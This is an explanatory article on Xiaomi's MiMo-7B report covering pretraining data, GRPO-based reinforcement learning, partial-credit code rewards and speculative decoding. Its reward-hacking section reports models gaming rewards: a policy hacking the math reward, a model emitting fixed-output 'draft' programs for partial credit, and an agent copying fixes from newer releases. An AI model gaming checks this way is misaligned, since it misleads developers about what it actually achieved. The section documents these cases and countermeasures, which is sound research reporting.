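# Xiaomi's MiMo-7B report: how a small reasoning model was pretrained and trained by reinforcement learning

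## What MiMo-7B is and how its base model was pretrained

MiMo-7B is a family of small language models for mathematics and programming from Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, home electronics and cars. Each has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Xiaomi put the models online under an open-source licence on 30 April 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *China AI rising* (2025) reported that day, so anyone can download and run them. *MiMo* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the technical report that Xiaomi (2025) dates to 12 May, describes how the company's language-model team trained them.

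Xia and colleagues write that most successful reinforcement learning work on reasoning, including open-source work, had started from fairly large models of around 32 billion parameters, especially when the goal was code. They add that people in the field doubted a small model could improve at mathematics and code together. They cite nobody for either point, so it is hard to say how firmly anyone held these views. They believed that the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and that anyone who wants a good reasoning model should therefore start building in reasoning during pretraining.

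At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes, which is too much for one.

### From next-token prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Pretraining starts with random parameters and a very large body of text. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it), averaged over the text. Achieving a low loss on a news story mostly takes knowledge of grammar and facts, but on a worked solution to an algebra problem it also takes some ability to pick the step that follows from the previous ones. This is why the MiMo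 team cared a lot about how many worked solutions the corpus contained.

This phase produces a base model, which only continues text. If given an exam question, the model may answer it or continue with more exam questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on the same prediction task, but with a much smaller set of questions and written answers. MiMo-7B's set had about 500,000 examples, some from open datasets and some from Xiaomi's own "distilled" data, in which another model wrote the answers. The team removed every question that shared a run of 16 words or tokens with an evaluation benchmark, removed answers that mixed languages or were incomplete, and kept at most eight answers per question.

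In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, generates several complete responses to a problem, called rollouts, rather than imitating a written answer. A fixed rule then scores each rollout. For mathematics, the rule checks the final answer against the known one; for code, it runs the program on test cases. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less so.

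This mechanism makes the team's belief plausible before any experiment. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the procedure samples sixteen rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. The other 98.4% of the time, all sixteen fail and get the same score, so there is no basis for reinforcing one over another. If the policy instead solves the problem one time in ten, the chance of at least one success is about 81%. So when a base model rarely produces a correct solution, reinforcement learning has very little to learn from, however well it is designed.

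### The five models

Xiaomi released four models in April 2025 and a fifth a month later.

| Model | Starting point | Training added |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base | Random parameters | Pretraining on roughly 25 trillion tokens |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | MiMo-7B-Base | SFT on about 500,000 examples |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | Reinforcement learning, with no SFT first |
| MiMo-7B-RL | MiMo-7B-SFT | Reinforcement learning |
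| MiMo-7B-RL-0530 | A second SFT model, from about 6 million examples | Reinforcement learning with a longer limit on responses |

RL-Zero and RL differ in whether SFT came first, so comparing them is the most useful way to see what the base model could do by itself. The fifth model's name is a little misleading because it suggests further training of MiMo-7B-RL. According to Xiaomi's model card, *MiMo-7B-RL*, the company instead returned to the SFT stage and enlarged the dataset twelvefold, then raised the maximum response length from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. The model's suffix comes from the date of that update, 30 May 2025.

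All five models share one architecture, a decoder-only Transformer with 36 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. In a decoder-only Transformer, the standard design for language models, each position can draw only on earlier ones. The architecture resembles that of the openly available Llama and Qwen models, but the team added a layer for multi-token prediction (MTP), which learns to predict a token beyond the next one.

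### Getting equations and code into the corpus

The pretraining text came from web pages, academic papers, books, program code and synthetic data. Xia and colleagues aimed to raise what they call reasoning density, the share of text in which someone works something out. Much of their effort went into keeping the text of this kind that was already on the web.

Web pages are stored as HTML, which mixes the main text with menus, advertisements and scripts, so a data team needs an extractor to pull out the part a person would read. Xiaomi's team found that commonly used extractors often lose equations and code snippets. A tutorial that says "substituting this into the second equation gives" with no equation after it is bad training text, because the step it introduces is missing. The team therefore wrote its own HTML extractor, with special handling for mathematics, code blocks and forum sites.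 It also improved its PDF tools to preserve the formulas and code in scientific papers and books. The report does not quantify how much text these changes recovered.

The team then removed duplicates, because the same page often appears in successive snapshots of the web, and repeated text wastes computation and encourages a model to memorise. They first removed pages with the same address and then used MinHash, a technique from the 1990s for finding near-copies. MinHash treats each document as a set of short fragments and measures the similarity of two sets A and B as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both together. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long. But if a random hash function gives each fragment a number, the probability that A and B have the same smallest number equals their similarity. A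 program can therefore store the minima from, say, 100 hash functions for each document, and two pages with a similarity of 0.8 will agree on about 80 of them. Xiaomi's engineers deduplicated all their web snapshots in less than a day.

Deduplication removes copies of good and bad documents alike, so the team then used quality scores for each document to correct the balance of the data.

Those scores came from small language models. Many earlier web corpora relied on hand-written rules, which typically discard a page if, for example, it has too many symbols or too few lines ending in a full stop. Such rules remove a lot of junk, but Xia and colleagues found that the common rule-based filters also discarded good pages of mathematics and code, which have many symbols and few full stops. They instead fine-tuned small models to tag each document with its subject area and with scores on several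 dimensions of quality. Reasoning depth seems to have been one of them, because the team later used a tag of that name to choose source material. The report does not include error rates for the taggers or a count of the pages they kept that the old rules would have dropped.

The last type of data is synthetic reasoning text written by stronger reasoning models. The team selected scientific and technical documents with high scores for reasoning depth and prompted models to analyse them and think them through at length. It also collected mathematics and programming problems and had reasoning models solve them. The synthetic data also includes responses to general requests, mostly for creative writing. The report does not explain why the team included these in a corpus for mathematics and code.

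Xia and colleagues write that in preliminary experiments synthetic reasoning data, unlike other data, could be used for an "extremely high number of epochs" without the risk of overfitting. An epoch is one pass through a dataset, and a model that makes too many passes usually overfits, which means it memorises the examples and stops improving on new text. If this holds, it matters a good deal, because solutions from strong models are expensive and a modest stock of them could serve for a very long training run. But the report makes the claim in one sentence and gives no data for it. It includes no loss curve and doesn't state the number of epochs or the size of the model used. The report also gives less overfitting as one reason to deduplicate web pages, so the claim that synthetic data is an exception needed evidence.

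### Three stages

The team did not mix all this together at once. It trained the base model in three stages, each with its own mixture.

| Stage | Mixture | Context length | Tokens (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All sources except synthetic responses to reasoning problems | 8,192 | about 17.8 trillion |
| 2 | Mathematics and code raised to about 70% | 8,192 | 4 trillion |
| 3 | About 10% synthetic responses added | 32,768 | 2 trillion |

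In stage 1, the team cut back material that is overrepresented on the web, such as advertisements, news and job postings, along with text that contained little knowledge or reasoning. It gave extra weight to high-quality text from professional fields. Stage 2 built on this selection but raised the share of mathematics and code to 70%, or about 2.8 trillion of the stage's 4 trillion tokens. The team expected this to improve the model's mathematics and coding without harming its general language ability, citing earlier work on a DeepSeek coding model.

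Stage 3 added the synthetic responses to mathematics, code and creative-writing queries. It also quadrupled the context length, the number of tokens the model can take into account, from 8,192 to 32,768. The longer context suits these responses because a reasoning model's solution to a hard problem, with its false starts and checks, can easily run past 8,000 tokens. To support it, the team raised a constant in the model's position encoding from 10,000 to 640,000. The encoding marks each token's place in the text by rotating parts of its vector, and a larger constant slows the rotations, which helps the model handle tokens that lie far apart. Each training step still covered just under 21 million tokens, because the number of sequences per step fell from 2,560 to 640.

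The token counts in the table are calculated from the learning rate schedule, because the description of the stages does not give them. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In stage 1 it rises over the first 84 billion tokens, stays level for 10.2 trillion and falls over another 7.5 trillion, for a total of 17.8 trillion. It then stays constant through the 4 trillion tokens of stage 2 and the first 1.5 trillion of stage 3, and falls again over the final 500 billion. The total for all three stages is 23.8 trillion tokens.

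Xia and colleagues state the total as "approximately 25 trillion" for both the dataset and the training run. The gap is about 1.2 trillion tokens, or 5%, and they don't comment on it. They probably rounded generously.

By the same arithmetic, the synthetic part is about 200 billion tokens (10% of stage 3's 2 trillion), less than 1% of everything the model trained on. Rocky (2025), in *Xiaomi also launched its own open-source reasoning model, Xiaomi MiMo*, an article on the April launch, also gives about 200 billion tokens for the synthetic reasoning data, so the estimate is likely close.

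The 200 billion is best read as an estimate of the synthetic responses in stage 3. It counts tokens processed, so the amount of distinct text could be much smaller if the team repeated this data over many epochs. Stage 1 excluded only the synthetic responses to reasoning problems, so model-written analyses of scientific documents were apparently in the mixture from the beginning. The total amount of synthetic text in the training run is therefore higher than 200 billion tokens, but Xiaomi doesn't report how large the earlier part was.

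### What Xiaomi kept back, and what it kept using

Xiaomi released the models' weights but not the training corpus. Outsiders can therefore run MiMo-7B-Base, but they can't rebuild it or search its training text for benchmark questions.

Xia and colleagues also don't name the models that wrote the synthetic data, calling them only "advanced reasoning models." This omission matters because a small model trained on 200 billion tokens of a stronger model's solutions partly imitates that model. Without the names, readers can't judge how much of MiMo-7B's ability came from other models, or from which ones.

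The report also doesn't compare data mixtures. The team could have trained a smaller model without the synthetic responses, or with 30% mathematics and code in stage 2 instead of 70%, and reported the difference. It may well have run such comparisons without publishing them. Five months later, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) did compare models pretrained with and without reasoning data, but it used a different training recipe. The MiMo-7B report describes what the team did and gives the finished model's scores, but readers can't tell which choices produced those scores.

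Xiaomi later used the recipe again at a much larger scale. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for any one token, and says its pretraining "largely follows" that of MiMo-7B. The model was trained on 27 trillion tokens, again in three stages. The first used 22 trillion tokens of general text. The second, which the team now called mid-training, used 4 trillion, with more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data. The third used 1 trillion and extended the context length from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, whereas MiMo-7B had reached 32,000 only at the end of its pretraining.

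Synthetic data made up 5% of the 4 trillion tokens in mid-training, or 200 billion tokens. That was half the synthetic share of MiMo-7B's final stage, but about the same number of synthetic tokens. The last stage followed the same mixture and would have added perhaps 50 billion more. The selection of natural text changed more visibly. The team now looked for material in which distant parts depend on each other, such as long web documents, whole code repositories, and records of how programmers discussed and changed the code. Such material suits a model meant to work as an agent on large software projects better than one meant to solve contest problems.

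Xiaomi's current models are MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which has 310 billion. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Pro was trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, images, video and audio, and Flash on 48 trillion.

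## The reinforcement learning recipe: problems, rewards and updates

After pretraining, Xiaomi's team trained MiMo-7B by reinforcement learning on 130,000 problems, 100,000 in mathematics and 30,000 in programming. The team needed problems whose answers a program could check and whose difficulty suited the model.

### Choosing the problems

The mathematics problems came from open datasets and Xiaomi's own collections of competition-level problems. The team used a language model to remove proofs, which have no final answer to match, and multiple-choice questions, which a policy can answer by guessing. It also removed duplicates and any overlap with the evaluation benchmarks. Some other groups had rewritten their problems so that every answer was an integer. Xiaomi's team kept the original problems, which it thought would make reward hacking less likely, where a policy earns reward without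 doing what the designers wanted.

The team then filtered the problems by difficulty. They discarded every problem that advanced reasoning models failed to solve, because such a problem is either too hard or has a wrong answer in its key. An SFT version of MiMo-7B then attempted each remaining problem 16 times, and the team dropped those with a pass rate above 90%. Solving 15 out of 16 is a pass rate of 93.75%, so a problem stayed only if the model failed it at least twice. According to *MiMo*, this removed "approximately 50% of easy problems", which probably means that the easy problems made up about half of the original set.

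The main risk with programming problems is faulty tests. The team removed problems that had no tests. If a problem came with a reference solution, the team ran it and removed the problem if the solution failed any test. If there was no reference solution, advanced reasoning models made 16 attempts at the problem, and the team removed it if no attempt passed any test. This check is much weaker, because a problem with nine wrong tests and one right one could still be kept. Finally, the team removed problems that MiMo-7B's SFT version solved in all 16 attempts.

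The team set no lower limit on MiMo-7B's pass rate. A mathematics problem that the model failed 16 times stayed in the training set if a stronger model could solve it. This makes sense for a policy that will improve, but some problems give no reward early in training.

### From scores to updates

The team scored math answers with Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses and compares expressions, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. For code, it built an online judge that runs programs on their test cases in parallel, sometimes hundreds per problem. The team did not reward good formatting or penalize length.

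The scores feed into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem q, the policy generates a group of G rollouts, o₁ to o_G, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes count for more. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, and training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise

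J(θ) = E[ (1 / Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σⱼ min( ρᵢⱼAᵢ, clip(ρᵢⱼ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)Aᵢ ) ]

where E is the average over problems and their groups of rollouts, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The ratio ρᵢⱼ is the probability that the current policy gives to token j of rollout i, divided by the probability that the policy gave it when it generated the rollout. (Xiaomi's formula writes this ratio for the whole response, but implementations of GRPO usually compute it for each token.) The ratio starts at 1 and drifts, because the team made 16 updates on each batch before generating new rollouts. Clipping limits the drift. Once a token in a successful rollout has a ratio above 1 + ε_high, the objective gains nothing from raising its probability further.

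The team made three changes to the original method, all taken from other research groups' work. One was to remove a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model. The team reports that the policy could then improve further and that training stayed stable.

The team also adopted dynamic sampling. They generated rollouts for more problems than a batch needed and dropped those that the policy always or never solved, since every advantage on those problems is zero. The extra generation slows training.

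The last change raised the upper clipping bound and left the lower one unchanged. Symmetric bounds mostly limit how much rare tokens can gain. If both bounds are 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2% in that round of updates, while one at 80% can climb to 96%. A higher upper bound lets an unusual step that led to a correct answer become common sooner, which helps keep the policy from settling on one way of answering. Xiaomi's report doesn't include the values of the bounds or an experiment that isolates any of the three changes.

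Dynamic sampling also gets more wasteful as the policy improves, because more problems reach a perfect pass rate and the team has to generate more rollouts to fill a batch. The team moved solved problems to an easy pool and drew from it 10% of the time, because deleting them had made the updates unstable in preliminary studies. The pool presumably helps because the policy sometimes starts failing an old problem again, which can then contribute to the update. The team says that the pool stabilised training, but it published no curves comparing training with and without it.

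### Partial credit for code

The pool handles problems that the policy always solves. Problems that the policy never solves are harder to handle, especially in programming. Many developers, including DeepSeek's, had rewarded a program only if it passed every test, so a program that failed on a single edge case received the same zero reward as an empty file.

Xiaomi's team modelled its solution on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where school students earn points for each subtask they complete. The team had several models attempt each problem many times and calculated a pass rate for every test case. It then grouped the tests into difficulty levels, treating those with lower pass rates as harder, and gave each level a share of the total score.

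The team designed two versions of this test-difficulty reward. In the strict version, a program earns a level's score only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier levels. The soft version splits each level's score equally among its tests, and a program earns the share for each test it passes.

Suppose the easy tests are worth 0.2 in total, the medium tests 0.3 and the hard tests 0.5. (These weights are invented.) A problem has four easy, four medium and two hard tests, and the policy writes four programs, none of which passes all ten tests.

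| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All easy, 3 of 4 medium, 1 of 2 hard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.675 |
| B | All easy, all medium, no hard | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | All easy, no others | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Program A's soft score is 0.2 + 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.675. Its strict score is only 0.2, because it failed one medium test and so gets no credit for the medium or hard level.

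Under all-or-nothing scoring, all four rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Both forms of partial credit make the group usable, but they reinforce different programs. Under the soft scheme, A has the highest advantage at 1.27, and B has 0.60. Under the strict scheme, B has 1.54 and A has −0.14, so training makes A slightly less likely. Partial credit helps only if dynamic sampling keeps groups like this one, and the team doesn't explain how its filter treats groups without a full solution.

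*MiMo*'s only evidence for this reward is a plot of training curves for the strict scheme, the soft scheme and a baseline. The accompanying discussion does not report final scores, the weights, the number of levels or which scheme the team used for the released models.

### Later tests of partial credit

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran a much more careful comparison, training three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and changing only the reward. When they replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the plain share of tests passed, one model learned faster at first, but none ended up consistently better.

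They also built a reward inspired by MiMo-7B's. They estimated the difficulty of each test from the pass rates of three models, sorted each problem's tests into easy, medium and hard thirds, and gave harder tests more weight. They tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. With this reward, the model scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. With an all-or-nothing reward, it scored 40.6% and 57.6%. The pass@1 gap is negligible, and the pass@16 gap amounts to about nine of the 403 test problems. That is too few to show that partial credit does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

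Li and colleagues found that among groups trained with the plain pass rate, 77.5% of those with any variation contained at least three different rewards, so a shortage of distinct scores wasn't the cause. Their explanation is that a program can pass many tests and still be far from a correct solution. In one example, the task is to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program multiplied everything into an enormous integer and divided, and it passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another used a better method but failed every test because of an easily fixed bug, so partial credit discouraged it and reinforced the slow program.

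Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on 392 problems for which no rollout in the group was fully correct. They made one small update from each group and measured whether a known correct solution became more probable. Its probability barely changed, because some rollouts raised it and others lowered it. A language model then judged how each failed program related to the correct one. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 57% of the groups had an update that favoured at least one program with a fundamentally wrong approach while penalising one that was close to correct. With GPT-5.4, the figure fell to between 22% and 27%, depending on the prompt.

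This is good evidence that more detailed rewards don't automatically improve a coding model, but it doesn't show whether MiMo-7B's reward worked. Li and colleagues used other models and stopped after 768 updates, while Xiaomi's team trained RL-Zero for at least 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues also had to guess at details that Xiaomi hadn't published. Their version resembles the soft scheme, and they didn't test the strict one. The strict scheme might have had the same problem, since a slow program that fails only on the largest inputs would still receive credit for the easy and medium tests.

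Other researchers have found gains, mostly with more elaborate weighting. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary* that easy tests usually outnumber hard ones. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a dataset of contest problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for an 8-billion-parameter model. When easy tests are this numerous, they can dominate the reward even if each has a small weight. When Wang and colleagues weighted tests by difficulty alone, the model scored 3.6 points higher than with all-or-nothing scoring on problems from the contest site Codeforces, but 1.8 points lower on the hard part of BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

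They got better results when they also divided each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty and added a separate reward for passing every test. Average scores rose by 1.26 points over all-or-nothing scoring when the model had one attempt, and by 3.12 when it could revise its program. MiMo-7B's soft scheme already does something like this division, because fifty easy tests are worth 0.2 in total, the same as four would be. Wang and colleagues' mixed result for difficulty weighting alone is therefore not direct evidence against MiMo-7B's scheme.

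In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the strict scheme. They ran the tests in order, stopped at the first failure and squared the share passed up to that point, so a program that failed halfway through earned 0.25. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 70.4%, compared with 68.2% without the squaring and 64.2% with all-or-nothing scoring. As in the strict scheme, a program that fails an early test gets no credit for later ones. But Fu and colleagues relied on the order of the tests and didn't measure their difficulty, and they trained the model partly on revising its own programs.

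Even a reward equal to the share of tests passed has given conflicting results. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), it raised the LiveCodeBench score from 59.2 to 61.0. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral discarded a third as much data during training when it used this reward, but the model scored 2% lower on the same benchmark.

The case for partial credit is strongest when full solutions are extremely rare. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model that learned to repair the annotations a verification tool needs to prove a program correct. Only 3.1% of its repairs passed verification at the start of training, when nearly all the reward came from credit for parts of a proof, but 68.8% passed by the end. MiMo-7B could already solve a good share of contest problems when reinforcement learning began, so it probably had less to gain from partial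 credit.

### Reward hacking with fixed rules

Xiaomi's team says it used only rule-based rewards to avoid reward hacking. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers, and a policy can learn to write answers that score well without being right. With a fixed rule there is no reward model to exploit, but a policy can still exploit any gap between what the rule checks and what the designers want, as happened in the team's own experiments.

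Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 of RL-Zero's training, code performance kept improving while mathematics performance fluctuated and declined. After examining the outputs, the team concluded that the policy was hacking the mathematics reward. They thought test cases made the code reward harder to hack, since a program has to produce the right output on many inputs, whereas a mathematics answer only has to match once. MiMo-7B-RL, which started from the SFT model, kept improving in both subjects.

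The hacking explanation is plausible, but *MiMo* gives no examples or counts of hacked answers. Training on two subjects at once can also cause interference, where updates that help one subject damage the other. The team could have distinguished the two explanations by plotting the mathematics reward during training beside the benchmark scores. Hacking should make the reward rise while the scores fall, whereas interference should make both fall. The team concluded that mathematics problems need careful selection, even though it had already filtered them to limit hacking.

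RL-Zero also began to mix languages within a response, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero had done, so the team added a penalty for this to the reward. A rule can easily detect Chinese characters in an English answer, but English words in a Chinese answer are harder to judge because equations and code legitimately contain them. The penalty reduced the mixing but did not eliminate it, and it gave the policy an incentive to answer in English whatever the language of the question.

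Partial credit can also lead to reward hacking if it is too easy to earn. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a reward of 0.2 for Lua programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. The model often presented its program as a "draft" that just printed a fixed answer such as "0". In two runs it solved 13% and 16% of held-out contest problems, compared with 25% for a model trained without the partial reward. MiMo-7B's scheme is safer because a program must pass tests to earn anything, though a fixed answer may still pass a few easy ones.

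Making partial credit conditional can limit such abuse. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a coding agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, but nothing if it breaks any feature that worked before.

By October 2026, when it published *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi still used GRPO and dynamic sampling, but it had supplemented rule-based rewards with AI graders for work on large software projects. On tasks that the model often solves, the reward is now the all-or-nothing test result multiplied by two scores, one for the quality of the code and one for how the model went about the work. A passing solution with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 earns 0.72, and any failing one earns 0, whereas MiMo-7B's reward distinguished among programs that failed. On other coding tasks, a grader compares the rollouts in a group and shifts advantage towards the better passing ones.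 Xiaomi also added a penalty for successful rollouts that are much longer than others in their group.

Tests were easier to exploit in this setting than in contest problems. When asked to repair a bug in an open-source package, the model sometimes downloaded a newer release and copied the fix. The team cut off network access and deleted leftover files and later code history that could reveal the answer. It then had a "hack agent" attack the training environments and repeated the clean-up until the agent found no more exploits. During training, the graders gave any confirmed hack zero reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout, but that figure excludes any the graders missed.

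## Faster generation: multi-token prediction and the rollout engine

During reinforcement learning, Xiaomi's team limited each problem and its response to a combined 32,768 tokens. MiMo-7B generates a response one token at a time, and for each token the graphics processor (GPU) reads nearly all the parameters from memory, about 15 gigabytes. An Nvidia A10, a common data-centre GPU, reads at most 600 gigabytes a second, so it can't produce more than about 40 tokens a second for a single response. Researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent measured 32 tokens a second, and at that speed a response of 32,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes.

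A GPU can generate many responses at once, reading the parameters only once for all of them. But responses in reinforcement learning vary a lot in length, and after the short ones finish, most GPUs are idle while a few long ones continue. In *Seer* (2025), this last phase took nearly half of the generation time in the worst case. Xiaomi's team used multi-token prediction to speed up individual responses and a scheduler called the Seamless Rollout Engine to reduce idle time.

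### Predicting one token further

After reading tokens t₁ to tᵢ, the main model computes a vector hᵢ and uses it to predict tᵢ₊₁. The MTP layer takes hᵢ and the next token tᵢ₊₁, and predicts tᵢ₊₂. Pretraining then minimises

L = L_next + λ L_MTP

where L_next is the usual prediction loss and L_MTP is the same loss for the token after next. The weight λ was 0.3 for the first 10.3 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that. The change came at about the point where the learning rate began to fall.

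Because the MTP layer takes hᵢ as input, the second loss also trains the main model to produce vectors that carry information about later tokens. Xiaomi's team took the idea from DeepSeek-V3 and says that it improves the model, but *MiMo* includes no comparison with a model trained without it. In preliminary studies, adding more MTP layers brought no improvement, so the team pretrained with one. That layer has 211 million parameters, less than 3% of the model.

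### Drafting and checking

After training, the layer can speed up generation through speculative decoding, in which a fast drafter proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Suppose the text so far is "The angles add up to 180" and the drafter proposes "degrees", a comma and "so". The main model processes all three in one pass, which gives its own prediction at every position. If its first two predictions match "degrees" and the comma but its third is "and", the program keeps the two matching tokens and replaces "so" with "and".

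That pass produced three tokens. It would have produced four if every draft token had matched, because the main model also predicts the token after the last draft. If the mismatch had been at "degrees", the pass would have produced only one token, as in ordinary generation. The program has to discard everything after the first mismatch because the later predictions were based on a token that is no longer in the text. Checking four positions takes only slightly longer than generating one token, because the GPU spends most of its time reading parameters and reads them once either way.

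Models often sample tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one, which requires a different rule for the check. If the drafter gave a token x probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)) (*LK Losses*, 2026). After a rejection, it samples a replacement from the tokens for which p(x) > q(x), in proportion to p(x) − q(x).

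Suppose the drafter gives "so" 60% and "thus" 40%, while the main model gives them 45% and 55%. The program always accepts a drafted "thus" and accepts a drafted "so" three times in four. It therefore writes "so" 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.75) and replaces each rejected "so" with "thus", which brings "thus" to 55%. These are exactly the main model's probabilities, so drafting changes the speed but not the distribution of outputs.

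Xiaomi's team made two copies of the MTP layer after pretraining so that the model could draft three tokens at a time. The team then fine-tuned the copies while keeping the main model and the original layer frozen. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the main model accepted about 90% of the first layer's drafts and more than 75% of the third's. This gives roughly 3.1 to 3.5 tokens per pass, depending on whether the third layer's rate counts only cases where the earlier drafts were accepted. The team doesn't specify this and gives no measured speedup.

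### Why Tencent's acceptance rates were lower

The released MiMo-7B-RL has only one MTP layer, and Xiaomi's sample code uses it to draft one token at a time. In *FastMTP*, Cai, Liang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) fed the layer's output back into the same layer to draft a second and a third token, first with the layer as released and then after retraining it.

| Drafting method | 1st draft accepted | 2nd | 3rd | Tokens per pass | Speedup |
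|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released layer, reused | 70% | 11% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.21× |
| Retrained layer, reused | 81% | 56% | 36% | 2.73 | 1.81× |
| Retrained layer, smaller draft vocabulary | not given | not given | not given | 2.66 | 2.03× |

These rates are cumulative, so a drafted token counts as accepted only if all the drafted tokens before it were too. The average number of tokens per pass is therefore one plus the sum of the rates, or 1 + 0.70 + 0.11 + 0.02 = 1.83 for the released layer.

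The second and third rates are so far below Xiaomi's mainly because Xiaomi tuned a separate layer for each position. The released layer was trained only on vectors from the main model, but Cai and colleagues gave it its own output instead.

The first-token acceptance rates are easier to reconcile, because both groups used the original layer as it was trained. Xiaomi tested it on competition mathematics, while the Tencent figure is an average over seven tasks, including conversation, summarisation and questions in Chinese, with responses cut off at 1,024 tokens. When the released layer drafted a single token, the main model accepted 83% of the drafts on mathematics and 64% on summaries. Mathematical reasoning is apparently easier to predict, and most of the remaining gap to Xiaomi's 90% could come from the cut-off, which keeps only the opening of a long solution.

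Cai and colleagues retrained the layer to draft three tokens ahead, using responses that MiMo-7B-RL wrote to 389,400 prompts and keeping the main model frozen. This took less than a day on one server. Training on these responses gave a speedup of 1.81×, compared with 1.67× for the datasets' original responses, which makes sense because the drafter has to predict what this particular model will write. In *AngelSpec* (2026), similar retraining raised the acceptance rate of the first drafted token from 79.9% to 81.4% and that of the third from 26.6% to 52.4%.

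Drafting also takes time. With the released layer, three drafts gave a smaller speedup than one (1.21× against 1.32×), although they produced slightly more tokens per pass. Each extra draft took about 11% as long as an ordinary pass. Most of that time probably goes to reading the output matrix, which the drafter needs to choose among 152,000 tokens. The matrix has about 620 million parameters, three times as many as the layer itself. Cai and colleagues therefore limited English drafts to the 32,000 most common tokens and Chinese drafts to 16,000. The main model still checked drafts against the full vocabulary, so the only risk was a few more rejections, and the speedup rose to 2.03×.

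For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi again pretrained one layer and copied it, but this time trained the resulting three layers together and released them all. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the model produced about 3.6 tokens per pass on web development and fewer on general knowledge questions, where the next token is less certain. At 3.6 tokens per pass, generation was up to 2.6 times as fast as without drafting.

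The team also saw a use for this in reinforcement learning. When only a few long responses are left, a GPU has plenty of unused computing power, and checking several drafted tokens at once uses some of it. Xiaomi doesn't say whether it did this when training MiMo-7B, but it did for MiMo-V2.6, with a new five-layer drafter that proposes a whole block of tokens in one pass. MiMo-7B's MTP layer stayed frozen during reinforcement learning while the policy changed, whereas the team fine-tuned the new drafter on responses from early in the run. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the new drafter's stretches of accepted tokens were 31.3% longer than those of the three-step MTP it replaced.

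### The Seamless Rollout Engine

MiMo-7B's training was synchronous. The policy generated a batch of responses, the team's software updated the parameters, and generation started again only after the update. The software was based on verl, an open-source library. Dynamic sampling increased the time spent waiting for slow responses, because it drops problems that the policy always or never solves. A simple implementation generates responses to one round of problems, waits for the slowest response, and scores them all. If too few problems are left, it starts another round and has to wait again.

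The Seamless Rollout Engine uses what the team calls continuous rollout instead of working in rounds. Whenever a GPU worker finishes a task, the engine scores the result, updates the share of problems that have been usable so far, and estimates whether the tasks still running will fill the batch. If the batch needs 100 more usable problems and 41% have been usable, the engine starts new tasks only if fewer than about 244 are running.

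Scoring also used to hold up the GPUs, because running a program on all its tests takes longer than checking a mathematics answer. The engine sends programs to dedicated servers for testing while the GPUs keep generating, which the team calls asynchronous reward computation.

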